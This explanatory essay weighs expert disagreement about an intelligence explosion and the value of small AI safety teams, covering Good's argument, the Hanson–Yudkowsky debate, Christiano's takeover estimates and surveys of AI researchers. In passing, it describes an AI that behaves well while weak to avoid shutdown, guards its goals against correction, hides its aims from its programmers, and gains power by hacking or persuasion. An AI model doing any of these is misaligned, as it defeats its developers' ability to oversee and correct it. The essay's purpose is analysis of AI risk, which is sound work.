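# How to weigh expert disagreement about an intelligence explosion and small AI safety teams

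## The two questions and who disagrees about them

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical surge in the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and make years of progress in months or less. The idea dates from the early decades of computing. AI researchers disagree about whether such a surge could happen, how sudden it would be and whether it would sustain itself.

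A second disagreement is about how to respond to a possible intelligence explosion. Since the early 2000s a few small organisations, mostly outside universities and technology companies, have tried to work out how to make very capable AI safe before anyone builds it. Many of their members are rationalists, part of a community that studies how to reason well and began to worry about AI long before most AI researchers did. Supporters credit these groups with seeing the problem early, while critics doubt that a handful of people can do useful work on machines that do not exist yet. A "small dedicated safety team" means any group of a few to a few dozen people whose main purpose is to reduce risk from advanced AI.

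Anyone assessing AI risk faces two questions. Could AI that improves AI set off a sudden, self-sustaining surge in capability? Are small, dedicated safety teams a useful response?

### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the classic version of the argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The reasoning then runs as follows:

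1. Suppose that people manage to build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so the machine is better at it than any person.
3. People designed this machine. A better designer could therefore produce a better machine.
4. That better machine is a better designer again, and the same reasoning applies to it and to its successors.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

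Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Safety researchers have worked on that condition since. In the same passage, Good wrongly predicted that such a machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later quoted the passage in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay that helped popularize the name "the singularity" for the event.

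Good did not want to stop anyone from building such a machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. An article on the technology site Gizmodo points out that retellings tend to leave out both this claim and the condition about docility.

The five steps don't specify a speed. A machine might need a week to design its successor, or thirty years, and each round might be quicker or slower than the last. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, described two opposing effects. Every improvement makes AI better at finding further improvements, but researchers, human or artificial, tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Much of the later dispute is about which effect is stronger.

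Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, would drive the explosion. Salamon (2011) suggested that it could start when an AI becomes better at AI design than the programmers who brought it that far. From then on, whatever improves the AI also improves "the thing that does the improving". A company whose current model does the research for its next model would fit the definition, since no single program has to rewrite its own code.

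Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it takes months or less, and slow if it takes years. Older writing tends to use "hard" and "soft" instead, and "foom" for a very fast takeoff by a single project.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Yudkowsky and colleagues, who dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction, warned that a very capable AI with some unrelated goal might find other uses for the energy and materials people need to live, even if it did not hate people. Such an AI might also behave well while it was weak, since its developers would otherwise shut it down, so a design could look safe in early tests without being safe.

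### How a small institute took up the problem

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI wrote in 2024 that the founders originally wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality.

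Yudkowsky gave up that assumption in stages. His early design document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, already described the features an AI would need to be benevolent. He recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what was wrong with them. The institute turned to the alignment problem around 2003 and called it "Friendly AI". That term covers more than "alignment" does today, since it requires an AI to have benevolent motives and to keep them while rewriting itself.

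From about 2006 to 2012, the institute put most of its effort into building communities and fields of inquiry, and it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on probability, bias and clear thinking, and founded the forum LessWrong. The community of readers that formed around them became known as the rationalists. Many also joined effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort.

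*AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of posts on strategy from the same circle, explains why an AI institute would teach people how to think. Nobody can try out several intelligence explosions and keep the one that went best. People would have to predict how one would go and choose what to do without experiments, so the quality of their reasoning matters more than it does in ordinary science. The series also listed forming a Friendly AI team among the possible responses.

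In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues at the institute proposed four lines of research: AI designs that keep stable goals while they modify themselves, safe emulation of human brains, models of AI risk, and better institutions for forecasting and international cooperation. "We are too small to carry out all the needed research ourselves," they wrote, and they hoped to get others started.

By 2013 the tone had changed, and the institute had handed rationality training to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and made technical research its main business. This research, which it came to call agent foundations, studied mathematically how to make an ideal reasoning agent reliable. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records Yudkowsky explaining the plan to a sceptical audience in October 2013. He said that civilisation did not seem to be handling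 the problem and that he did not expect this to change, so the mission was to "just go do it". The strategy was to gather people who could map the theoretical problems that had to be solved to build a safe AI, and to find enough money to pay them.

That plan combined two proposals. A small team would work out the theory of safe AI in advance, and the same team, or one like it, would then build the first such AI. MIRI's leaders disagreed about the second proposal. In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, wrote that he was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should attempt to build a Friendly AI, and that the two had settled on compromise wording for the mission statement. Members of the community still argue about how serious the idea of building one was. Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of the idea, treats it as the institute's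 actual plan in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). One researcher who replied to Dai's post had taken it for something closer to a thought experiment, useful for exposing weak designs. The distinction between the two proposals matters when judging small teams, because someone can welcome their theoretical work and still be alarmed by the idea of them building the AI.

These efforts were tiny by the standards of the technology industry. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy examined MIRI in 2016, the institute was spending about $2 million a year, and its director wanted a budget of $3–4 million, enough for nine core researchers and a few more in supporting roles. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research. It also noted that MIRI was outside mainstream academia and that few people had the background to judge its work.

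### Why the answer to one question bears on the other

If one project reaches the threshold first and its AI pulls far ahead of every rival within weeks, nobody would have time to release a flawed version, watch it fail and correct it. The outcome for everyone would depend on that one system's goals.

Those goals would probably last. Yudkowsky and colleagues used the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill people. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to, because he can foresee that he would then kill people. An AI that can predict the effects of modifying itself should protect its goals in the same way. This is good if the developers chose the right goals, but the AI would also protect a mistake, which would be very bad.

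On these assumptions, somebody has to solve the safety problem beforehand, but a small group could have enough people to do it. If the first project got the design right, no treaty or mass movement would be necessary. Yudkowsky thought it far easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to push through a global political change, and this was a large part of the appeal.

If progress is gradual and many companies and countries share in it, weaker systems will go wrong before stronger ones exist, and engineers can study the failures. Governments will have years to react. Most safety work can then draw on feedback from real systems, and the people best placed to do it will be those with access to them. A small team that started decades early would have spent much of its time guessing what the machines would look like, and could easily have guessed wrong.

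In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, disagreed about whether an AI's safe behavior in testing would carry over to the real world. Yudkowsky worried that it would not. An AI might pass ten thousand trials in simulation and then act once in the real world, but that last case does not come from the same distribution as the trials, and the difference grows if the AI has become far more intelligent in the meantime. He also worried that each change the AI made to its own code could permanently distort its purpose. Steinhardt doubted this. He thought a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked before would function badly as well as unsafely, so ordinary engineering would tend to weed it out. He also was not persuaded that safety had to be built in from the start. He thought that the more technical safety research was done, the later in the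 process developers could add safety.

The two questions are loosely linked. A person can expect a fast takeoff and still think that no small team could solve the problem in time, or expect a slow one and value small teams for other reasons, such as their role as outside critics of the companies. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, expects a soft takeoff, in which many sectors of society adjust together, but still considers an AI that escapes human control worth long study. Even Yudkowsky did not claim to be certain of a sudden jump. He argued that a plan made for slow progress fails disastrously if the jump comes, while preparing for a jump keeps some of its value if progress is slow.

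### The people in the dispute

For decades the question stayed at the margins of AI research. By 2026 it was part of the leading companies' planning, and Anthropic was publishing figures on how much of its code its own model wrote, according to a sceptical essay by Salvaggio (2026), *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. That September, Chan and 21 co-authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, warned in a paper that a year's worth of advances could arrive within weeks. They thought an intelligence explosion far from certain, as Olson (2026) noted in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

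Researchers at frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models, work with systems and internal measurements that outsiders never see. They also have money and reputation at stake, and their employers decide what the public learns. When Anthropic commissioned the evaluation organisation METR to estimate how much AI was speeding up its research, Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, according to Salvaggio.

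Academic AI researchers are a much larger and more varied group. They know how and where the methods work or fail, and they have less direct stake in any one company's success. But most do not study the long-run pace of AI, so a survey of the field collects many opinions from people who have spent little time on the question.

Economists approach the question through the study of growth, asking how much extra output a given amount of extra research produces. They tend to see AI as the latest in a long line of tools that help people make better tools. The economist Robin Hanson argued for that view in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, and his *Fund UberTool?* is part of that debate. A reply to Yudkowsky on the economics site Econlib (2016) shows how narrow the disagreement can be. Its author accepts that an AI might hide its real aims from its programmers until it was nearly sure of winning, but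 rejects Yudkowsky's claim about rapid gains in capability and thinks Hanson won the debate.

Forecasters merit attention because they have a method and, unlike most people in the other groups, a scored record of past predictions. Some are superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, usually on questions about politics or economics that resolve within a year or two. Few are specialists in AI.

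Dedicated safety researchers have thought about the two questions longest and in the most detail. The group began with MIRI and a few allies and now includes independent organisations and teams inside the frontier laboratories. People usually enter this work because they already think the danger is serious, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks.

The groups also overlap, and people move between them. Paul Christiano worked on mathematical logic with MIRI in 2013, and in 2016 he was one of the technical advisers whom Open Philanthropy asked to review MIRI's papers. Dario Amodei, another of those advisers, had questioned Yudkowsky's strategy in the 2013 conversation and doubted that an AI built from opaque, statistically trained parts would necessarily be dangerous. He later co-founded Anthropic, which he now runs.

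## Splitting the dispute into separate claims

Yudkowsky's 2013 plan rested on a series of assumptions, and its critics don't all reject the same one. One sceptic might think that AI will never do original research. Another might expect it to do nearly all research within a few years, but doubt that a dozen mathematicians working in advance could make that any safer.

It helps to split the dispute into eight claims:

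1. AI can do AI research, including most of the work that human researchers now do.
2. Automated research accelerates itself, because each improvement brings the next one sooner.
3. The acceleration takes months or less.
4. One project gains a decisive lead, too large for any rival or government to overcome.
5. The outcome is dangerous by default, unless someone takes special care to prevent it.
6. Work done in advance helps.
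7. A small team can do that work.
8. This particular team can do it.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Measurements inside AI companies bear on whether AI can do research, but not on whether rivals would copy the results. A machine learning researcher may know a lot about the first question but no more than anyone else about the second. How good a particular team is depends mostly on its work and its people.

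Only some of the claims depend on earlier ones, too. Research can't accelerate itself unless AI can do research, but AI could be dangerous without any one project getting ahead of the others. Someone who rejects the fourth claim may still accept the fifth and sixth.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two men argued in late 2008 about a fast takeoff. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, and sometimes this forms a loop, as when faster computers help engineers design chips for still faster computers. If the loop is short and the help is strong, all its tools can improve quickly. UberTool plans to find such a loop, keep the improvements to itself and continue until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked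 what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out soon, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the world's economic growth rate.

His real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and he foresaw those tools in detail long before almost anyone else. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. It's hard to think of a better head start, but the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at making tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

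Hanson argued in *Friendly Teams* (2008) that Engelbart hadn't missed some crucial idea, and that a trip forward in time to see modern computers would not have helped him much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should escape this when UberTool could not. In another post he listed things that help competitors keep up with a leader, such as information leaks and shared standards. He thought leaks were the main reason the gains from farming and industry went to many groups rather than one.

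Yudkowsky replied with a much older example. For billions of years after the Big Bang, stars formed more or less by accident, and a long-lived star did not pass its advantages on to later stars. Then a molecule began to copy itself, with occasional errors. Some of the faulty copies were better at copying, so they spread and produced variants of their own. All life on Earth descends from that molecule, and nobody could have predicted this by extending the earlier trend. Yudkowsky counted the human brain as another such break. He thought the important change was a new way of searching for improvements, in which each success fed back into the search. Hanson accepted this history but doubted that it was the right guide to AI. He preferred to rely on what economists had learned from studying innovation and growth.

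They also agreed that Engelbart could never have taken over the world. Yudkowsky's explanation was that each improvement helped too little in making the next one. Suppose Engelbart expected easier text editing to make a writer 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into dealing with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%, because most of the effort goes into thinking, which an editing program can't do. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own work 50% more productive speeds up its progress by 0.5%.

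Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron releases *k* more neutrons on average. In the simplest version, a first gain of size 1 leads to a second gain of size *k*, a third of size *k*², and so on. If *k* is below 1, the gains add up to 1/(1 − *k*):

- With *k* = 0.5, the total is 2.
- With *k* = 0.9, the total is 10.
- With *k* = 1 or more, the total has no limit until something outside the process stops it.

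Engelbart's *k* was far below 1. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could be different because it could do the thinking that Engelbart's tools left to people. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he later named the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue. Researchers now try to estimate these returns with models of the returns to research effort.

Yudkowsky could grant that a tool needs thousands of small ideas and still expect a fast takeoff, if the AI could produce those ideas itself. The crux (the question whose answer would change someone's mind) is therefore how much of AI progress can happen inside one project.

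The table gives their positions in 2008 on the first six claims.

| Claim | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do AI research | Accepted, but expected copies of human brains running on computers to come first | Accepted, and expected AI written by programmers to come first |
| Automated research accelerates itself | Accepted faster growth for the whole economy, but doubted a runaway process inside one project | Accepted for a sufficiently capable AI, but not for ordinary computer tools |
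| The acceleration takes months or less | Partly accepted: a transition of a few years at most, then extremely fast growth | Thought it a serious possibility |
| One project gains a decisive lead | Disputed | Thought it a serious possibility |
| The outcome is dangerous by default | Accepted an almost unprecedented risk, and worried more if one competitor could dominate | Accepted, unless the developers got the AI's goals right |
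| Work done in advance helps | Accepted that some people should be working on it | Accepted |

Hanson extrapolated from the history of economic growth and expected another abrupt jump, after which the world economy would double somewhere between once a week and once a month. He gave a 25–50% chance that the historical pattern would not continue. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project would capture the gains.

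Hanson described his largest disagreement with Yudkowsky as the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. This scenario combines three claims: the AI is hand-coded, its rise is sudden, and it leaves everyone else behind. Companies train the leading AI systems of 2026 on huge amounts of data instead of hand-coding them or copying them from brains, so both men were wrong about the likely method. They could still be right or wrong about the speed and the lead.

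Hanson and Yudkowsky also had to separate the question of whether one AI would gain a dominant lead from the question of whether it would be dangerous. In one post Hanson wrote as if an innovation were "unfriendly" whenever it let one competitor dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected that an AI more powerful than all its rivals might harm nobody if it had good goals, and Hanson reworded the sentence.

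Hanson's point about small insights also bears on the seventh claim. It is a strong reason to doubt that a small team could build very capable AI before everyone else. It is a weaker objection to a team that works out some theory of safe AI and publishes it, because the team can draw on a large community and that community can use the theory.

### Christiano on slow takeoff and danger

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that economic statistics could test. Under his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes this definition alongside older ones.

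At 3% growth a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would be faster than any growth in living memory. It could be a four-year doubling followed immediately by a one-year doubling, five years in all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries, so two people can both predict a slow takeoff and mean very different things.

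AI Impacts looked for historical cases that would count against Christiano's expectation of a warning period, in which output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Finding so few gives his expectation some support, though economic output that long ago has to be estimated.

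Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build AI that is merely very powerful, and that this weaker AI will already change the world. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this claim. Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year, with no visible boom, until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He pointed out that regulation and habit delay the use of new technology. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval and distribution take most of the time. If he is right, world output would give little warning, because AI could be close to dangerous while the economy still looked normal.

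According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a slow takeoff would make it obvious that something terrifying was under way before the situation was desperate. But *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* gives a reason to think a slow takeoff could be worse. If a project threatens a sudden catastrophe, others can name a clear line it should not cross, but researchers may take a series of small, increasingly dangerous steps without properly checking the risk of each one.

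Christiano always took the danger seriously. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (reported in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance over those three years at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development, but thought the risk would still be exceptionally high if they did.

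A week later, Christiano gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shorter-term estimates in *Paul Christiano* (2026). He thought the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He put the chance of superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) within a year at about one in three on the current path. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

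Christiano now talks about a rapid intelligence explosion as a real possibility, and his main worry for the next year is that companies are automating AI research, so these numbers should not be read as a forecast of slow but dangerous progress. His view of speed may well have changed since 2018, probably more than his general picture of the danger. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

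Some people who expect a fast takeoff don't rely on it to argue that AI will lead to disaster. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a sudden takeoff as fairly likely. But its case for disaster only assumes that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, however long that takes. The possibility of a sudden takeoff affects how soon people should act, because they might get little warning.

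The same split appeared that month in a podcast discussion between the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan. They disagreed separately about how well such AIs would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice.

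### Multiplying the claims

Suppose someone gives each of the first five claims an 80% chance. Each looks likely, but if they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%.

The claims probably aren't independent. If AI turns out to be very good at research, several of them become more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a world in which each claim has a 95% chance of being true, and a 50% chance of a world in which each has a 65% chance. The average for each claim is still 80%, but the chance that all five are true rises to about 44%. It could be as high as 80% if the claims were always true or false together. Some claims may also make others less likely. If AI makes research easy for everybody, rivals may catch up more quickly, which makes a decisive lead less likely.

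It is safer to estimate each claim assuming the earlier ones are true. For example, the chance of a decisive lead becomes the chance of a lead *given* an acceleration that takes months. Multiplying these conditional estimates gives the probability that all the claims are true, whether or not they are independent. If every conditional estimate is 80%, the result is again 33%, so it matters whether a person's 80% is conditional.

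That 33% is the chance of one scenario, in which research speeds up within months, one project wins and the result is dangerous. The chance of disaster is higher, since AI could also be dangerous if it develops more slowly or in many places. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the first four are all true about 41% of the time. If the chance of disaster in the other 59% of cases is 25%, those cases add about 15 percentage points, for a total of 48%.

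The opposite error is to keep inventing steps until the conclusion looks unlikely. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, twenty give about 1%, and twenty at 95% each still give only 36%. These products can be too low if success at one step makes the next more likely, or if there is a way around a failed step. For example, getting to work involves waking up, finding your keys, catching the bus and so on. People usually get there because someone who has woken up will almost certainly find their keys, and if the bus doesn't come they can take a taxi.

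Hanson and Yudkowsky touched on both errors in 2008. Hanson thought people tend to keep adding compatible details to their pictures of the distant future, however many are already there. Each new detail can make a story more vivid but not more likely. Yudkowsky replied that this was no reason to believe the opposite of every detail. Doubting a story with nine parts means expecting at least one part to be wrong, and the other eight may be right.

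In a related complaint, Yudkowsky said in 2021 that when he sketched one way a sudden takeoff could happen, people treated the sketch as the foundation of his whole view and thought that changing any detail refuted it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had earlier objected that MIRI's case depended on too specific a scenario. Judging an objection like Karnofsky's requires checking whether the conclusion would fail if any one detail were removed.

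Suppose a critic says that an AI could take over only if it first invented molecular machines. That invention belongs in the chain of required steps if no other route exists. If the AI could also gain power by hacking or by persuading people, molecular machines are one route out of several, and the probabilities combine differently. Three independent routes with a 30% chance each give a 66% chance that at least one works. Multiplying the three chances, as if the AI needed every route, gives less than 3%.

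## Finding out what AI researchers believe

One way to put numbers on the eight claims is to survey AI researchers. A figure such as "half of researchers expect X" depends on who was invited, who replied, what the words in the question meant and how the surveyors summarised the answers.

Survey results can depend a lot on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how likely the audience at a Harvard event thought it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. AI researchers answering nearly the same question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The audience chose to come, so it probably included a larger share of worried people than the field does. The wording also differed slightly, and AI had improved for two more years by the time of the event.

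The 5% median and the 16.2% mean come from the same researchers' answers, so a journalist can accurately report either figure. The mean is higher because a few researchers gave very high numbers, which barely affect the median.

### Kruel's email interviews

From 2011 to 2013 Alexander Kruel, a member of LessWrong, emailed questions to AI researchers and a few people from other fields, and published their replies. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) collects them. Kruel asked how likely a human-level AI was to modify itself into a vastly superhuman one within hours, within days or within five years. He also asked how likely "badly done" AI was to cause human extinction, meaning AI that can modify itself and that nobody has proved safe. Finally, he asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before building it, and how much more money that work needed.

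Seven researchers answered in two of the early rounds:

| Researcher | Vastly superhuman within hours / days / five years | Extinction from badly done AI | More safety work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson | 5% / 50% / 90% | 0.01% this century | A little more now, and far more as human-level AI gets closer |
| Hector Levesque | "Good" | Low | Watch for risks, as with any technology |
| David Plaisted | "A far out possibility" | Expected people to take precautions | Yes, build in some kind of ethical system |
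| Peter Bentley | "It won't happen" | Extremely unlikely, and only if the AI was too stupid | Saw no danger from clever AI |
| Tim Finin | 0.01% / 0.01% / 1% | 0.1% | No |
| Brandon Rohrer | Below 1% | Below 1% | No more |
| Pat Hayes | Zero | Zero | No |

Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, thought a leap within five years very likely but was much more worried about terrorists with nuclear weapons. Levesque also thought there was a good chance of a leap, and he ranked AI below other threats, such as climate change. Bentley ruled out a leap, and the only danger he saw was that people might rely too much on a bad machine. Whether researchers expect an explosion is therefore a separate question from whether they think AI is dangerous, and a survey about one is poor evidence about the other.

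Researchers' answers also depend on their definitions, as Nilsson's 90% shows. He thought intelligence had too many parts for a single "human level", so he substituted his own test: whether AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do. He used the same test for *superhuman* intelligence. A machine could pass it without being vastly superhuman, so his 90% may refer to a much smaller advance than Kruel had in mind. Hayes rejected the phrase "human-level" altogether. Kruel later asked instead about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

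Answers about safety work ranged from a flat no to Nilsson's view that it should gradually increase. Plaisted thought people paid too little attention to the risks, but he wasn't worried yet himself because the problems of AI still seemed so hard.

Seven replies are too few to represent a field, and Kruel chose whom to write to. Eleven more people wrote back without answering or asked him not to publish their answers. One called speculation about AI a waste of time. Another was happy to see probabilities collected, but only from well-informed people, and did not feel well informed enough. The results therefore leave out researchers who refuse to give a number, and they may well think differently from those who give one.

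Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a more systematic survey from the same period. Their median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

### Who answered the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, using almost the same questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. For the larger one, in October 2023, the survey team collected the names of people who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and got replies from 2,778 people, or 15% of the working addresses.

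They offered each person $50 for about 16 minutes' work and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views on risk would not affect whether they took part. A low response rate biases the results less if the people who reply resemble those who don't.

To check this, they used public information to compare random samples of respondents and non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This makes the survey weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because employees of frontier laboratories see evidence that academics don't. It is somewhat reassuring that respondents from industry and academia gave the same median chance of extinction, 5%.

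Critics suspected that people already worried about AI were overrepresented in the sample. Grace, the lead author, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the median was still 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. It was 9% among those who had thought a lot about these effects. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more, and a single survey cannot separate the two.

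The researchers also showed most questions to only a random fraction of the respondents, to keep the survey short. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so a small number of answers does not mean that most people skipped the question.

### What they said about an intelligence explosion

Respondents read a short version of the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. According to the argument, this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Respondents then chose one of five ranges for the probability that the argument was "broadly correct".

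*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the full distribution for the 2016 survey:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

In 2022 and 2023 the median answer was "about even". The majority that Grace and colleagues report for 2023 includes everyone who chose "about even", a band that starts at 41%, so it counts a researcher who thinks the argument is probably wrong and gives it 45%. Secondary accounts often misstate this result as 53% of researchers thinking an explosion at least 50% likely. Counting the 2016 answers in the same way gives 50%, but only 29% chose "likely" or "quite likely". No more than half of the respondents can have chosen those two bands in 2023, because the median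 fell in the band below them. The chart in the published paper has its labels the wrong way round, with "quite likely" beside 0–20%.

Also, only 299 of the survey's 2,778 participants answered this question, according to the preprint of the paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). With a sample that small, chance alone could move a result near 50% by about six points either way, so 53% is hard to tell apart from an even split.

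Agreeing with the argument is also not the same as predicting an explosion. The argument starts with an "if" and says what the feedback loop *could* do. Two other questions asked for forecasts, starting from the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answers in 2023 were:

| | 2 years afterwards | 30 years afterwards |
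|---|---|---|
| Technological progress is dramatically faster worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

Grace and colleagues concluded that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously. The 10% figure is the closest to an estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, but it covers two years, which is much longer than "months or less", so the same people would presumably have given a fast takeoff less than 10%.

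These forecasts don't perfectly match the dispute, because they start from the arrival of high-level machine intelligence. AI that does excellent AI research but can't wire a house doesn't meet that definition, but it might still start a software intelligence explosion, one driven by better algorithms, data and code without more or better chips. A person who expects the surge before high-level machine intelligence has no obvious place to say so.

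### Two questions with nearly the same meaning

Some respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

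The answers were decades apart:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The researchers don't know why there is a 69-year gap. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and these concrete examples may have reminded them how much a job involves. Some may also have pictured employers actually replacing their staff, despite the instructions.

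Other answers are hard to reconcile too. The forecast was 24 years for machines doing every task, but 27 years for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, even though that is one of the tasks.

Even reversing the question changed the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and the combined answer was 17 years away. They gave the other half fixed dates and asked for probabilities, and those answers put the 50% point 34 years away. To get the 2047 date, they fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves with equal weight on the two groups, and found where the average crossed 50%. It is possible that few respondents had that year in mind.

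Members of the public can be even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether they first saw examples of the odds of rare events.

The changes between surveys are probably more reliable than the dates, since the wording stayed the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date for every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Researchers had clearly come to expect human-level AI sooner, though their answers to the two questions were still 69 years apart. Someone estimating AI risk could reasonably use the shift toward earlier dates and treat 2047 and 2116 as two points in a wide range.

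### Panels and newer surveys

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. Most of the newer evidence comes from smaller groups. The interviews with 25 researchers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) are more useful for finding out why people disagree than for counting how many do. METR (2025) asked directly how much automated AI research would speed up progress, but its pilot survey had only 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters.

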